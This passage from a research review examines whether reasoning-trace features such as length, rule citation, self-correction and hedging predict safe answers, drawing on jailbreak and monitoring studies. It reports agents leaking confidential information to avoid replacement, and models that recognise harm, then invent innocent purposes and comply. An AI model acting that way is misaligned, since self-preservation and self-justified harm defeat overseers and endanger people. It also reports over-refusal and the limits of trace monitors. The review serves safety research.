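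The share of safety text is more informative than length. In every row, it is 1.8 to 3.9 times as high in traces that ended in refusal as in traces that ended in compliance. But a single cutoff would not work at every level, because the average refusal at level 3 has a smaller share (24.8%) than the average compliant trace at level 1 (27.2%). A monitor with a cutoff of 26% would misclassify a trace at either average. It would have to estimate the prompt's difficulty before it could set a better cutoff.

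The amount of safety text might generalize across levels better than the share does. Multiplying each share by the average length in its row gives roughly 200 to 300 tokens of safety text for refusals and 70 to 130 for compliant traces. This assumes that refusals and compliant traces are equally long. If the refusals at level 3 averaged only 500 tokens, the compliant traces there would have to average about 1,530 to produce the overall mean. Refusals would then contain about 124 tokens of safety text and compliant traces about 98, and most of the gap would disappear.

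The same rough figures only partly support the researchers' theory that more complex prompts require more safety judgements. The estimated amount in refusals rises from about 204 tokens at level 1 to 298 at level 2, then falls to 272 at level 3. If refusals were shorter than compliant traces, the amount at level 3 would be even lower.

The content of the extra text may help explain why longer reasoning made the DeepSeek-R1 models less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* gives an example in which a user asks for help with a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. The 7-billion-parameter model's trace treats this as a problem to solve and begins with where to start. More reasoning of that kind brings the model closer to a harmful answer, but more reasoning that finds and applies a rule, as in the prompt-injection tests, can make the answer safer.

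### Training on short traces

If length itself made answers safer, models trained on long safety traces should become safer than models trained on short ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 responses to harmless ones, and varied the kind of trace that came with the safe responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long traces, either as it normally would or under instructions to refuse firmly and consistently. GPT-4o wrote the short traces and also template traces that checked each request against eight categories of harm. The final version paired each harmful prompt with an empty trace and a fixed refusal.

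The researchers then tested each model on 50 harmful questions, both plain and under two attacks, and on 150 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Traces used in training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Long, ordinary | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Long, with firm refusals | 5.7% | 7.5% |
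| Short | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Template | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Empty | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The short and template traces worked about as well as the better kind of long trace. With only 50 questions, each tested in three ways, the gap between 5.7% and 6.8% is fewer than two answers per model. The gap between the two kinds of long trace was far larger, so content mattered much more than length.

Zhang and colleagues found that all three successful kinds of trace analysed the request, checked it against a policy or a list of harms, and formulated a refusal. The long ones also considered other readings of the request, such as that the user might only be curious, but this rarely changed the judgement. According to the researchers, the extra text gives an attacker more to exploit without improving the decision.

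Short traces did slightly better than long ones on average, but in the smallest model they raised the over-refusal rate to 12.0%, compared with 6.7% for the long traces with firm refusals. In Qwen3-14B, the template traces produced the lowest attack success rate of the three successful kinds (2.7%) but also the highest over-refusal rate (14.7%). A fixed checklist may catch more disguised requests partly because it makes the model more likely to refuse any request.

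The long and short traces also had different writers. In a further test on the smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the long traces with firm refusals and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short ones. The attack success rate was 14.7% for both, about twice the rate with the original writers. The choice of writer therefore mattered more than trace length.

Training with empty traces gave the least consistent results. The smallest model's attack success rate stayed at 63.3%. Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, the best result for that model, but its score on a programming benchmark also fell, from 63.9% to 25.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe decisions need at least a little reasoning, but the Qwen3-14B result shows that a model can learn to refuse without any.

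### How robust the model was to begin with

The benefit of more reasoning may also depend on the model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation when answering helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can use more reasoning to follow a safety instruction only if the attack leaves it able to understand the input and the instruction. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most.

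The researchers tested this hypothesis on models that take both images and text, using images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Three related models had seen different amounts of such images in training. In one experiment, the researchers repeated an instruction meant to help the model resist, and counted how many steps an attack algorithm needed to succeed. With strong alterations, five repetitions raised the average from 6.2 steps to 7.4 for the least robust model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust one. With weaker alterations, the model of intermediate robustness also benefited more clearly, and its average rose from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, since weaker alterations leave an image closer to those the model was trained on.

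The researchers also had the three models reason step by step about 200 altered images, since repeating an instruction is not the same as writing a longer trace. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the middle one, and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the least robust. The last gain was not statistically significant by their threshold. In a separate reasoning model, thousands of extra tokens produced a significant gain only after the researchers made the part that processes images more robust.

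All of this evidence comes from altered images, so applying the hypothesis to refusals is an extrapolation. It would fit the results of Ri and colleagues, though. Of their four models, GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success rate and was the only one in which more reasoning reduced compliance with harmful prompts. But four models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-OSS-20B also refused more harmless prompts when it reasoned, so it may have become more cautious rather than better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. OpenAI developed both GPT-OSS-20B and the o1 models, so similar training could explain why reasoning lowered attack success in both.

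## Does stating the rule or naming the harm go with a safer answer?

In the training experiment on long and short traces, the traces that made models safer checked each request against a policy or a list of harms. A trace that does this may name a harm in the request or cite a rule about the response. A model can do either and still comply with the request, and whether it complies seems to depend largely on how its developers trained it.

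### Training a model to recall the rules

Deliberative alignment is the best-known attempt to make rule recall part of the decision. Older methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, use the written policy only to label training examples, so the model has to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI instead taught its o-series models the text of the policy, in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
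2. Give this model prompts on sensitive subjects, with the relevant policy text in the system prompt, and collect its traces and answers. A second model, which can see the policy, filters out the poor ones.
3. Delete the policy text and fine-tune the model on what remains, which is the user's request, a trace that refers to the policy, and the answer. The model now has to produce the policy from memory.
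4. Apply reinforcement learning, with a judge model that can see the policy and rewards answers that follow it.

OpenAI's published example begins with a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user wants to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find them. In the trace, o1 decodes the request letter by letter, writes that running such a site might be legal, consults the policy, classifies the request as seeking help with wrongdoing, and decides to refuse. At least the decoding was probably necessary.

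In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024, and refused fewer harmless prompts. A general reluctance to answer would not produce both results. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its ability to recall policies. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks were essentially designed against models without o1's training.

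Ablation studies, which test a method with one part removed, come closer to isolating the cause. In their introduction, reproduced in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, Guan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the policy-based traces gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined its safety reasoning, so both stages apparently helped. But this is evidence about the training method as a whole. It doesn't show whether a trace that cites the policy is more likely to end in a safe answer than another trace from the same model, which is what matters for monitoring.

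### How much the rule itself contributes

Some later experiments put the rules in front of the model, so that it doesn't have to remember them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, wrote 103 rules for five uses of a chatbot, such as telling stories to children or planning trips. About half were safety rules and half concerned helpfulness or format. They tested models on 1,500 prompts, two thirds of them unsafe, and scored each response as

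score = (1 − V) × (0.3 + 0.7B)

where V is 1 if the response breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and B is the share of the relevant helpfulness rules that it follows. An unsafe response scores 0, a safe one that follows half of the helpfulness rules scores 0.65, and a bare refusal that follows none of them scores 0.3.

The ALIGN3 method makes the model reason about the helpfulness rules first, then revise its plan for safety, then check everything against the full list of rules. It raised the average score of Qwen3-14B from 51.0% to 62.9%. Every model had the rules in its prompt, with or without ALIGN3, so the gain came from the way the model reasoned about them. The score combines safety and helpfulness, so the gain could reflect fewer broken safety rules, more helpful safe answers, or both.

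*RePolicy* (2026) isolates the step of naming a rule more directly, in guard models that judge whether another model's actions as an agent are safe. During reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one version to select the relevant policy explicitly before its verdict and another without that step. The version with the step did better on all six benchmarks, by about 2.3 points of F1 on average and at most 5.9. Earlier fine-tuning had already raised the overall F1 from 58.5 to 87.0, so the gain from explicit selection was modest. Unlike a guard model, a chat model also has to act on the verdict it reaches.

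Other results are less favourable to rule citation. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data was of little use, and has the model look them up instead. During reinforcement learning, the model developed a bias towards looking up rules, which the researchers had to correct for. If a model looks up the rules for almost every request, the lookup reveals little about whether the answer is safe. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning scored as safer in nearly all harm categories than one fine-tuned on STAR-1, a training set built on traces that cite policies.

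### Safe and unsafe answers from the same model

Models can learn to reason about policies without reliably learning to follow them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tests this on six small models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger reasoning models, the teachers, wrote traces with the policy in their context. The researchers then removed the policy and fine-tuned the small models on the resulting data, as in OpenAI's third step. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer.

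The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In a substantial fraction of cases where a student had given an unsafe answer, more than half of its eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses still tended to contain reasoning, so the presence of reasoning alone did not distinguish them from the safe ones.

Similarity to the student model's behaviour before safety training did help separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The researchers compared the activations of the original and retrained models at the last token of each response, and found them more alike when the response was unsafe. Choosing the response with the least similar activations out of the eight reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%. After reinforcement learning, the same selection method still reduced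 attack success by 22% to 48%.

The paper attributes the unsafe answers to behaviour that survives from the original model. That is plausible, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The training examples taught the students a particular style of refusal, so any refusal in that style would differ from what the original model tends to write.

With sets of eight responses, researchers could also test rule recall directly by marking which traces cite a policy and comparing the answers within each prompt. The paper's main analysis compares activations and token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether traces that cite a rule go with safer answers to the same prompt.

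### Citing a rule to justify breaking it

A model can even cite a rule in its trace as an excuse for causing harm. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested models as company email agents. Each agent discovered that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this through a harmful action such as leaking confidential information. Without safety training, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54%.

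Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations with policy-based traces, modelled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, reduced these rates to 48% and 14%. Training the models on documents that discussed the rules and the reasons for them before fine-tuning reduced the rates further, to 5% and 7%. With much more fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without the documents, so the weaker results from fine-tuning alone may partly reflect too few examples.

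In another experiment, the researchers compared three versions of the same five rules and read the models' reasoning. Some traces reinterpreted the safety policy to justify a harmful action, which the researchers call policy misuse. In the Qwen2.5 model, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% when they added more detailed subrules, and 2% when they added explanations of the values behind the rules. In the Qwen3 model, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

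A monitor that counted rule citations as a sign of safety would misclassify these traces. Thezvi similarly distinguishes knowing the rules from following them in the way their writers would want. He argues that deliberative alignment helps a model that is already trying to comply make fewer mistakes, but could also help a badly aligned model do the wrong thing more effectively. Li and colleagues' agents differ greatly from chat models facing harmful requests, so policy misuse may be more or less common in refusals.

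### Recognising harm without refusing

Naming the harm is weaker evidence of a safe answer than citing a rule, because it doesn't commit the model to any response. Yang searched the harmful responses of nine models for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "is illegal and unethical". About 80% of the responses contained at least one, and about a third mentioned educational purposes. Yang concludes that the models usually recognized that the requests were harmful and answered anyway.

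The 80% figure appears to cover the trace and the final answer together, so it can't show how often a model named the harm in its trace but not in its answer. Yang describes models weighing legality and ethics in their traces, and blames those passages for the keyword-based judges' precision of only 60%. The figure would also include answers that give harmful instructions after a warning.

The list of phrases is also loose. It includes "is not", "never", "must" and "Hello!", which could all appear in a response with no moral content. A much narrower search gave the opposite impression. Yang searched the traces for explicit safety checks, such as a sentence about first checking whether the content is safe, and found them in less than 0.5% of traces for every group of models. But the search phrases closely matched a sentence Yang inserted in another experiment, so they would have missed most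 other ways of mentioning safety.

More importantly, Yang doesn't report how many safe responses contained one of the phrases. If 95% did, then among 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, 95 safe and 80 harmful ones would contain a phrase. Selecting those responses would raise the share of safe ones only from 50% to 54%. The true figure could easily be that high, since most refusals contain an apology or the word "cannot".

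Wei and colleagues found safety text both in compliant traces and in traces that ended in refusal, but it made up a much smaller share of the compliant ones. The share of a trace that deals with the harm is therefore more informative than whether the harm comes up at all.

The case from Chan and colleagues is harder to explain away. A model from the s1.1 series gave harmful instructions after its trace described the task as illegal and ruled out responding. The developers of s1.1 had fine-tuned safety-trained models on 1,000 examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Such fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals, and many developers of open-weight models release the fine-tuned models without further safety training. Chan and colleagues note that traces from these models often contain both recognition of the harm and plans for carrying out the task, and that either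 can precede a refusal or a harmful answer.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked inside models for the point where recognition and refusal come apart. They trained a probe on 256 examples, some of them refusals of harmful prompts and the rest normal replies from ordinary conversations. For the activations h at a given token, the probe computes

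refusal score = σ(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then applied it to every token in the prompt and trace, and rescaled the token positions to a 0–100 scale so they could average the probe's outputs across traces of different lengths.

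In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score for harmful prompts rose gradually, levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the trace. The researchers named this drop the refusal cliff. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking models, which did better on the same benchmarks, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

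The drop occurs at the closing delimiter and the tokens around it, which are nearly identical in every trace, so a text monitor would detect nothing unusual there. A trace could contain many accurate statements about harm and still give the monitor no sign that the model was about to comply.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the position of the drop, they ran each head's output through the probe separately to see whether it raised or lowered the score. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before any intervention, the rate was between 19% and 38% for the two DeepSeek models on the same two benchmarks.

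These attack success rates cover only harmful prompts, so the models may also have begun to refuse harmless ones. The researchers warn that a head may serve several purposes and that models can compensate for disabled parts. They recommend further training rather than disabling heads. They fine-tuned the two DeepSeek models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of a set of 40,000. Attack success rates were 3% to 6%, compared with 1% to 2.5% after training on the full set. The success of such a small set suggests that the models already recognised most of the harm and mainly had to learn to act on it.

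The plateau might show only that the model has detected what the request is about, rather than an intention to refuse, which is how Yin and colleagues interpret a high score. Every refusal in the training data answered a harmful prompt and every normal reply came from ordinary conversation, so the probe could reach high accuracy partly by detecting harmful subject matter. It never had to separate refusals from compliance among harmful prompts. The experiment with the attention heads is better evidence that the final drop matters, because it changed the answers.

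On either reading, the model represents the harm throughout the trace and complies anyway. The length of the trace also matters. When the researchers cut the trace short and inserted the closing delimiter themselves, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often, as in the earlier experiments on DeepSeek models. This is possibly because training on mathematics and science teaches a model that a long trace leads to a solution. Such data contains few refusals, so the end of a long trace may have become a cue to comply.

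### When rule recall is informative

How well a cited rule predicts a safe answer probably depends on what the model's training rewarded. Deliberative alignment rewards answers that follow the policy, and its fine-tuning examples pair a recalled rule with an answer that obeys it. If a model trained this way applies a rule to the request in its trace and concludes that it must refuse, the trace should be good evidence that it will refuse. OpenAI's results are consistent with this but do not test it, because they compare models, not individual traces.

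How the trace applies the rule should matter more than whether it mentions the rule. A model that recalls its policy for every sensitive request will also cite it before helpful answers, which is correct when the policy allows the request. A program that searches for the word "policy" would miss how the trace applied it. A human or machine reader could check whether the trace draws the conclusion that the rule supports, which is also how to catch policy misuse.

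In models like s1.1 and the DeepSeek distillations, reasoning training has weakened the link between recognising a harm and refusing to help with it. Their traces can still describe the harm accurately, because the models retain the knowledge, but the description is a better guide to whether the prompt is harmful than to whether the answer is safe. It therefore adds little for a monitor that can already read the prompt.

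These two groups differ in size, developer and training data as well as in safety training, and a fair comparison would count rule citations the same way in both. Good safety training also changes which failures remain. When a prompt shows no visible harmful intent, like those the automated attacker used against the o1 models, the trace may state no rule and name no harm because nothing in the request calls for either. Neither marker would then distinguish that trace from the trace for an innocent question.

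## Do self-correction and hedging go with a safer answer?

Partway through a reasoning trace, a model may question the request, drop a plan it has started, or leave a point open with "perhaps". In mathematics, self-correction lets a model recover from a wrong step. The benefit for safety is less certain, because a model can reconsider a refusal as well as a harmful plan. Several studies have examined self-correction in responses to harmful requests, but the evidence on hedging comes almost entirely from questions with a right answer.

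### Self-questioning before safe answers

The most direct evidence that self-correction goes with safer answers comes from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*. They gave 100 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and used a safety classifier to judge the final answers. After they excluded abnormal cases, 49 safe answers and 38 unsafe ones remained. They then used GPT-4.1 to sort the paragraphs of each trace into four types: questions about whether the request might be unsafe or against the rules ("question"), refusals or attempts to steer away from harm ("safe"), exploration or planning of the task ("harmful"), and description only ("neutral").

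| Type of paragraph | Before the 49 safe answers | Before the 38 unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 69 (15%) | 23 (4%) |
| Safe | 100 (22%) | 28 (5%) |
| Harmful | 177 (39%) | 421 (80%) |
| Neutral | 110 (24%) | 51 (10%) |

Traces contained an average of 0.6 question paragraphs before unsafe answers and 1.4 before safe ones, so Kim and colleagues' description of them as nearly absent before unsafe answers is too strong. The gap is wider in percentages because the unsafe traces also contained about 11 harmful paragraphs each, compared with fewer than four in the safe traces. The counts don't show how many traces contained a question at all, so a few traces could account for many of the question paragraphs.

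Question paragraphs were the most likely type to lead directly to a safe one. To see whether they arose from hesitation, the researchers measured the entropy of the model's predictions just before each paragraph:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v as the next token, and the sum is over all possible tokens. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. It averaged 1.296 before question paragraphs and 1.473 before the other types (p = 0.032), so the questions did not follow unusual uncertainty. Kim and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning, and they built a defence that inserts a safety reminder at these points.

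A simpler explanation is that the measurement covers only the next token, the first word of the new paragraph. If the model usually opens its questions with "Wait", that word is easy to predict even when the decision about helping is unsettled. The result is evidence against the idea that hesitation causes the questions, but it does not show that the decision was already settled.

This comparison supports only the across-prompt claim, since the model answered each prompt once, and it included no harmless prompts.

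### Recovering from a harmful start

Strictly, a model self-corrects only if it starts on something harmful and then turns back. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, looked for this in Olmo-3-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two small Qwen3 models. They used 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and scored the traces and final answers separately with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content. Most traces stayed largely safe. When a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too.

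The DeepSeek model seems to have recovered far more often, since even its safe answers followed traces with an average of 3.6 harmful paragraphs. The labels probably explain part of the difference, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to label any discussion of a possible harmful plan as harmful. In one published example, it gave that label to a paragraph about keeping the language of an irresponsible campaign respectful. It is much easier for a model to reach a safe answer after a paragraph like that than after a detailed plan.

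Training can make models reconsider more often. RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), teaches models to recover from flawed reasoning. On WildJailbreak, a model trained this way reflected on its own reasoning in 74.2% of cases, versus 43.9% for a model trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning. When the researchers supplied the opening of the trace, 68.9% of the first reflections came after the first quarter of the model's continuation. These figures compare two models, so they don't show whether traces with reflections ended in safer answers than traces without them.

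### Changes of stance that leave the answer unchanged

Ri and colleagues tested whether a visible change of mind affects the answer. They generated four traces with each of their four models for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every sentence −1 if it leaned towards refusal or raised a safety concern, +1 if it leaned towards compliance, and 0 if it did neither. Each sentence received the majority label. A swing is a change from one leaning to the other.

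For each swing, the researchers cut the trace in two places, after the last sentence with the old stance and after the last sentence with the new one. From each cut the model produced 100 final answers without any further reasoning. The effect of the swing is

shift = s × (q_after − q_before)

where q is the share of the 100 answers that refuse, and s is +1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. A positive shift means that the answers moved in the same direction as the text.

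Suppose the trace about the neighbour's flat first leans towards helping and then raises the possibility of burglary. If 30 of 100 answers are refusals at the first cut and 80 of 100 at the second, the shift is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If 98 are refusals at the first cut and 99 at the second, the shift is only 0.01, even though the text is the same, because a refusal was already almost certain before the trace mentioned burglary.

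Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing in stance, depending on the model, and 73% to 77% of swings came when the outcome was already locked. This helps explain why 71% to 92% of swings were performative, meaning they had no significant effect on the answer. Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer toward the new stance.

| Model | Swings per trace | Swings with a significant effect, per trace | Share with an effect |
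|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

The amount of visible back-and-forth is a poor guide to how much a model deliberates. Qwen3-8B swings nearly four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, but the two have almost the same number of swings that matter. The swings are also concentrated in a minority of traces. At most 34% of Olmo's traces contain any swings, so those that do must average at least four.

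Two features of the method could make swings look less effective than they are. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and one mislabelled sentence in a steady passage creates two false swings, neither of which would affect the answer. Also, 100 answers per cut would often be too few to detect a real change of less than about 14 percentage points when refusals and compliance are evenly balanced. Neither problem is likely to overturn the main result, because most swings came when nearly all the answers already agreed.

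The significant effects are unlikely to be mostly chance, because nearly all of them shifted the answers in the direction the text favored. Random variation would shift answers in the opposite direction about as often.

### How both findings can be right

Kim and colleagues found a correlation, while Ri and colleagues tested for causation. If a model writes a safety question only because its refusals usually include one, Kim and colleagues would still count it. But comparing the final answers when the trace is cut just before the question and just after it would show almost no shift.

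The two studies also cover partly different sentences. Ri and colleagues count a safety concern as leaning towards refusal, so a trace that questions the request from the first line and then refuses contains no swing. Their analysis would therefore leave out many of the questions that Kim and colleagues counted. It also includes swings towards compliance, which Kim and colleagues did not count as self-questioning.

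Some of the questions may still have changed the outcome. The models Ri and colleagues tested produced roughly 90 to 190 effective swings per 1,000 traces, a non-negligible minority. The DeepSeek model may have had more opportunity to change its answer, because it complied with 38 of the 87 requests even though they were not disguised.

Researchers could measure how much the questions matter by resampling a trace from just before a question and comparing the continuations that include a question with those that don't, but neither study did this.

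### When reconsideration leads to compliance

Second thoughts can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models that reason their way into helping with a plainly harmful request, even though the user hasn't tried to trick them. Asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime and that it needed to be careful. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had mentioned no such purpose, and went on to outline the theft.

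Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight models whose developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code. The underlying models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts before that training and with 60% to 95% after it. In 20% to 60% of the cases where the trained models complied, the trace contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, such as an invented innocent purpose or an assumption that the question was hypothetical. GPT-5 identified these traces with a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0% against human labels. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful.

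To test the effect of a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers stopped the model after it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it that way. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. They compared two scores calculated from the model's activations, one for its tendency to comply and one for the request's perceived harmfulness. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less.

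This is good evidence that the sentences affect the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they affect its answer, because Yong and Bach do not report how often the rewritten sentences led to a refusal. In a separate experiment, they artificially raised the harmfulness score just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often the more they raised it. The two experiments make it plausible that self-jailbreaking contributes to harmful answers, but they do not show how often the model would have complied without it.

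Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, report a much higher rate. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the risk and then overridden its own judgement. For the full DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. They sorted these cases into three types:

- In "warning" cases, which made up 57% to 59% depending on the model, the trace treats a disclaimer as enough to make a harmful answer acceptable.
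- In "benign reframing" cases, 37% to 41% of the total, the model reinterprets a harmful purpose as an innocent one.
- In the remaining 2% to 5%, the model gets lost in contradictory instructions and reasons its way to compliance by mistake.

Only benign reframing closely matches the examples that Yong and Bach give. If only that type is counted, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 falls to about 38% of unsafe answers, well within Yong and Bach's range. Mao and colleagues also used different prompts, taken from WildJailbreak. In these prompts the attacker often supplies a cover story, so some of the excuses may have come from the user rather than the model.

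Self-jailbreaking is also an unreliable warning sign. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a small amount of safety data. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests, but about 37% of the traces behind its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking. A monitor that flagged every excuse the model made for the user would raise many false alarms on the retrained version, even though the same excuses often preceded harmful answers in the original.

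Self-questioning and self-jailbreaking can appear in the same paragraph. One example that Kim and colleagues label as a question begins with "Wait", warns against promoting anything harmful, and then speculates that the user may be working on an awareness programme. Yong and Bach's method might well classify that speculation as self-jailbreaking, but the trace ended in a safe answer. In another trace, s1.1-7B wrote that it needed to be careful and should think again, and then explained how to build a website promoting hate crimes.

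### Hedging and correct answers

Outside safety, hedging in a trace does carry information about the answer. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare the number of hedges in a trace, such as "maybe" or "not sure", with the number of phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify":

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with three hedges and one check scores 3 / 2 = 1.5, and a trace without hedges always scores 0. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to resolve it. Models express doubt in different words, so the researchers built a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of its traces.

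They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in science, logic and general knowledge. The quarter of traces with no hedges led to the right answer 96% of the time. Across all traces, the ratio separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for trace length. Combining the ratio with the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.79.

The usefulness of hedge-free traces varied greatly between models. They made up 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces but only 0.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and only four of Gemini's seven led to the right answer. Anthropic and Google both provide summaries instead of full traces, so a summary's wording may affect the count as much as the reasoning does. The results also pool different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the correlation.

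Hedges in final answers are less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely above chance. The researchers also removed essential information from the questions, for example by asking which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming the chief. When the models guessed wrongly instead of asking for clarification, they hedged about as rarely as in their other wrong answers.

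The two studies used different questions and measured hedging differently, so they don't establish that traces contain doubts missing from final answers. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), hedging was also informative outside a trace. Four leading models labelled what teachers said in class and briefly explained each label. Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on words such as "might" and "could" as explanations of correct ones.

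How much confidence a hedge reflects also depends on the task. For each hedge, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimated 13 models' confidence from how often other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimates from one task were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from that task and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks.

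Each model's hedges ranked in a fairly consistent order from task to task, but largely because the ranking included unhedged sentences as a category. Without that category, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all may therefore be more informative than which hedge it uses. This would fit the high accuracy of traces without hedges.

A model can also keep expressing doubt after its answer is fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked how likely a model was to give its eventual answer after each sentence of its trace, mostly in mathematics and logic. In the earlier part of a trace, models often settled on one answer and then revised it. After the answer had become fixed, GPT-OSS-20B still opened many sentences with hedges or announced that it would check its result, although neither had much effect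 on its answer. The study kept only problems where the trace helped, so the pattern was not limited to problems too easy to need reasoning. A simple count of words such as "wait" would therefore mix real revisions with expressions of doubt that barely affect the answer.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about helping

None of these studies of hedging measured whether the final answer was safe. We can't assume their results apply to safety, because hedges often express a different kind of doubt when a request is risky. In a science problem, the model is unsure whether something is true, and more doubt generally means a higher chance of error. With a risky request, the model may instead be unsure whether it should help, and that doubt can go with either a safer or a less safe answer. Four invented sentences from a trace about the neighbour's flat show the difference.

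| Sentence in the trace | What the doubt is about | What it suggests about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps they live there and have lost the key." | The user's purpose | The model is moving towards helping |
| "Perhaps they don't have permission." | The user's purpose | The model is moving towards refusal |
| "I'm not sure whether my guidelines cover this." | The rule | Either outcome is possible |
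| "I'm not sure which tool would fit this lock." | A fact needed for the task | The model is probably already working on the task |

A program that counts hedges would treat all four alike. In a science problem, the fourth would be a sign of likely error, but here it mainly indicates compliance. It might even mean the model will comply so badly that a graded judge counts the answer as safe. Phrases that announce a check are just as ambiguous, since the model could be checking the request against a policy or checking that the instructions it is writing will work.

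The right response to doubt about the user also depends on the request. "Perhaps they are a researcher" is a typical self-jailbreaking sentence when someone asks how to steal credit card details, but it may be correct, and prevent an unnecessary refusal, when a student asks how a historical poison worked. *AdvChain* (2025) includes training examples of the opposite error, in which the trace wrongly labels a harmless prompt as harmful and briefly settles on a refusal. Self-correction then leads away from the refusal and towards the better answer.

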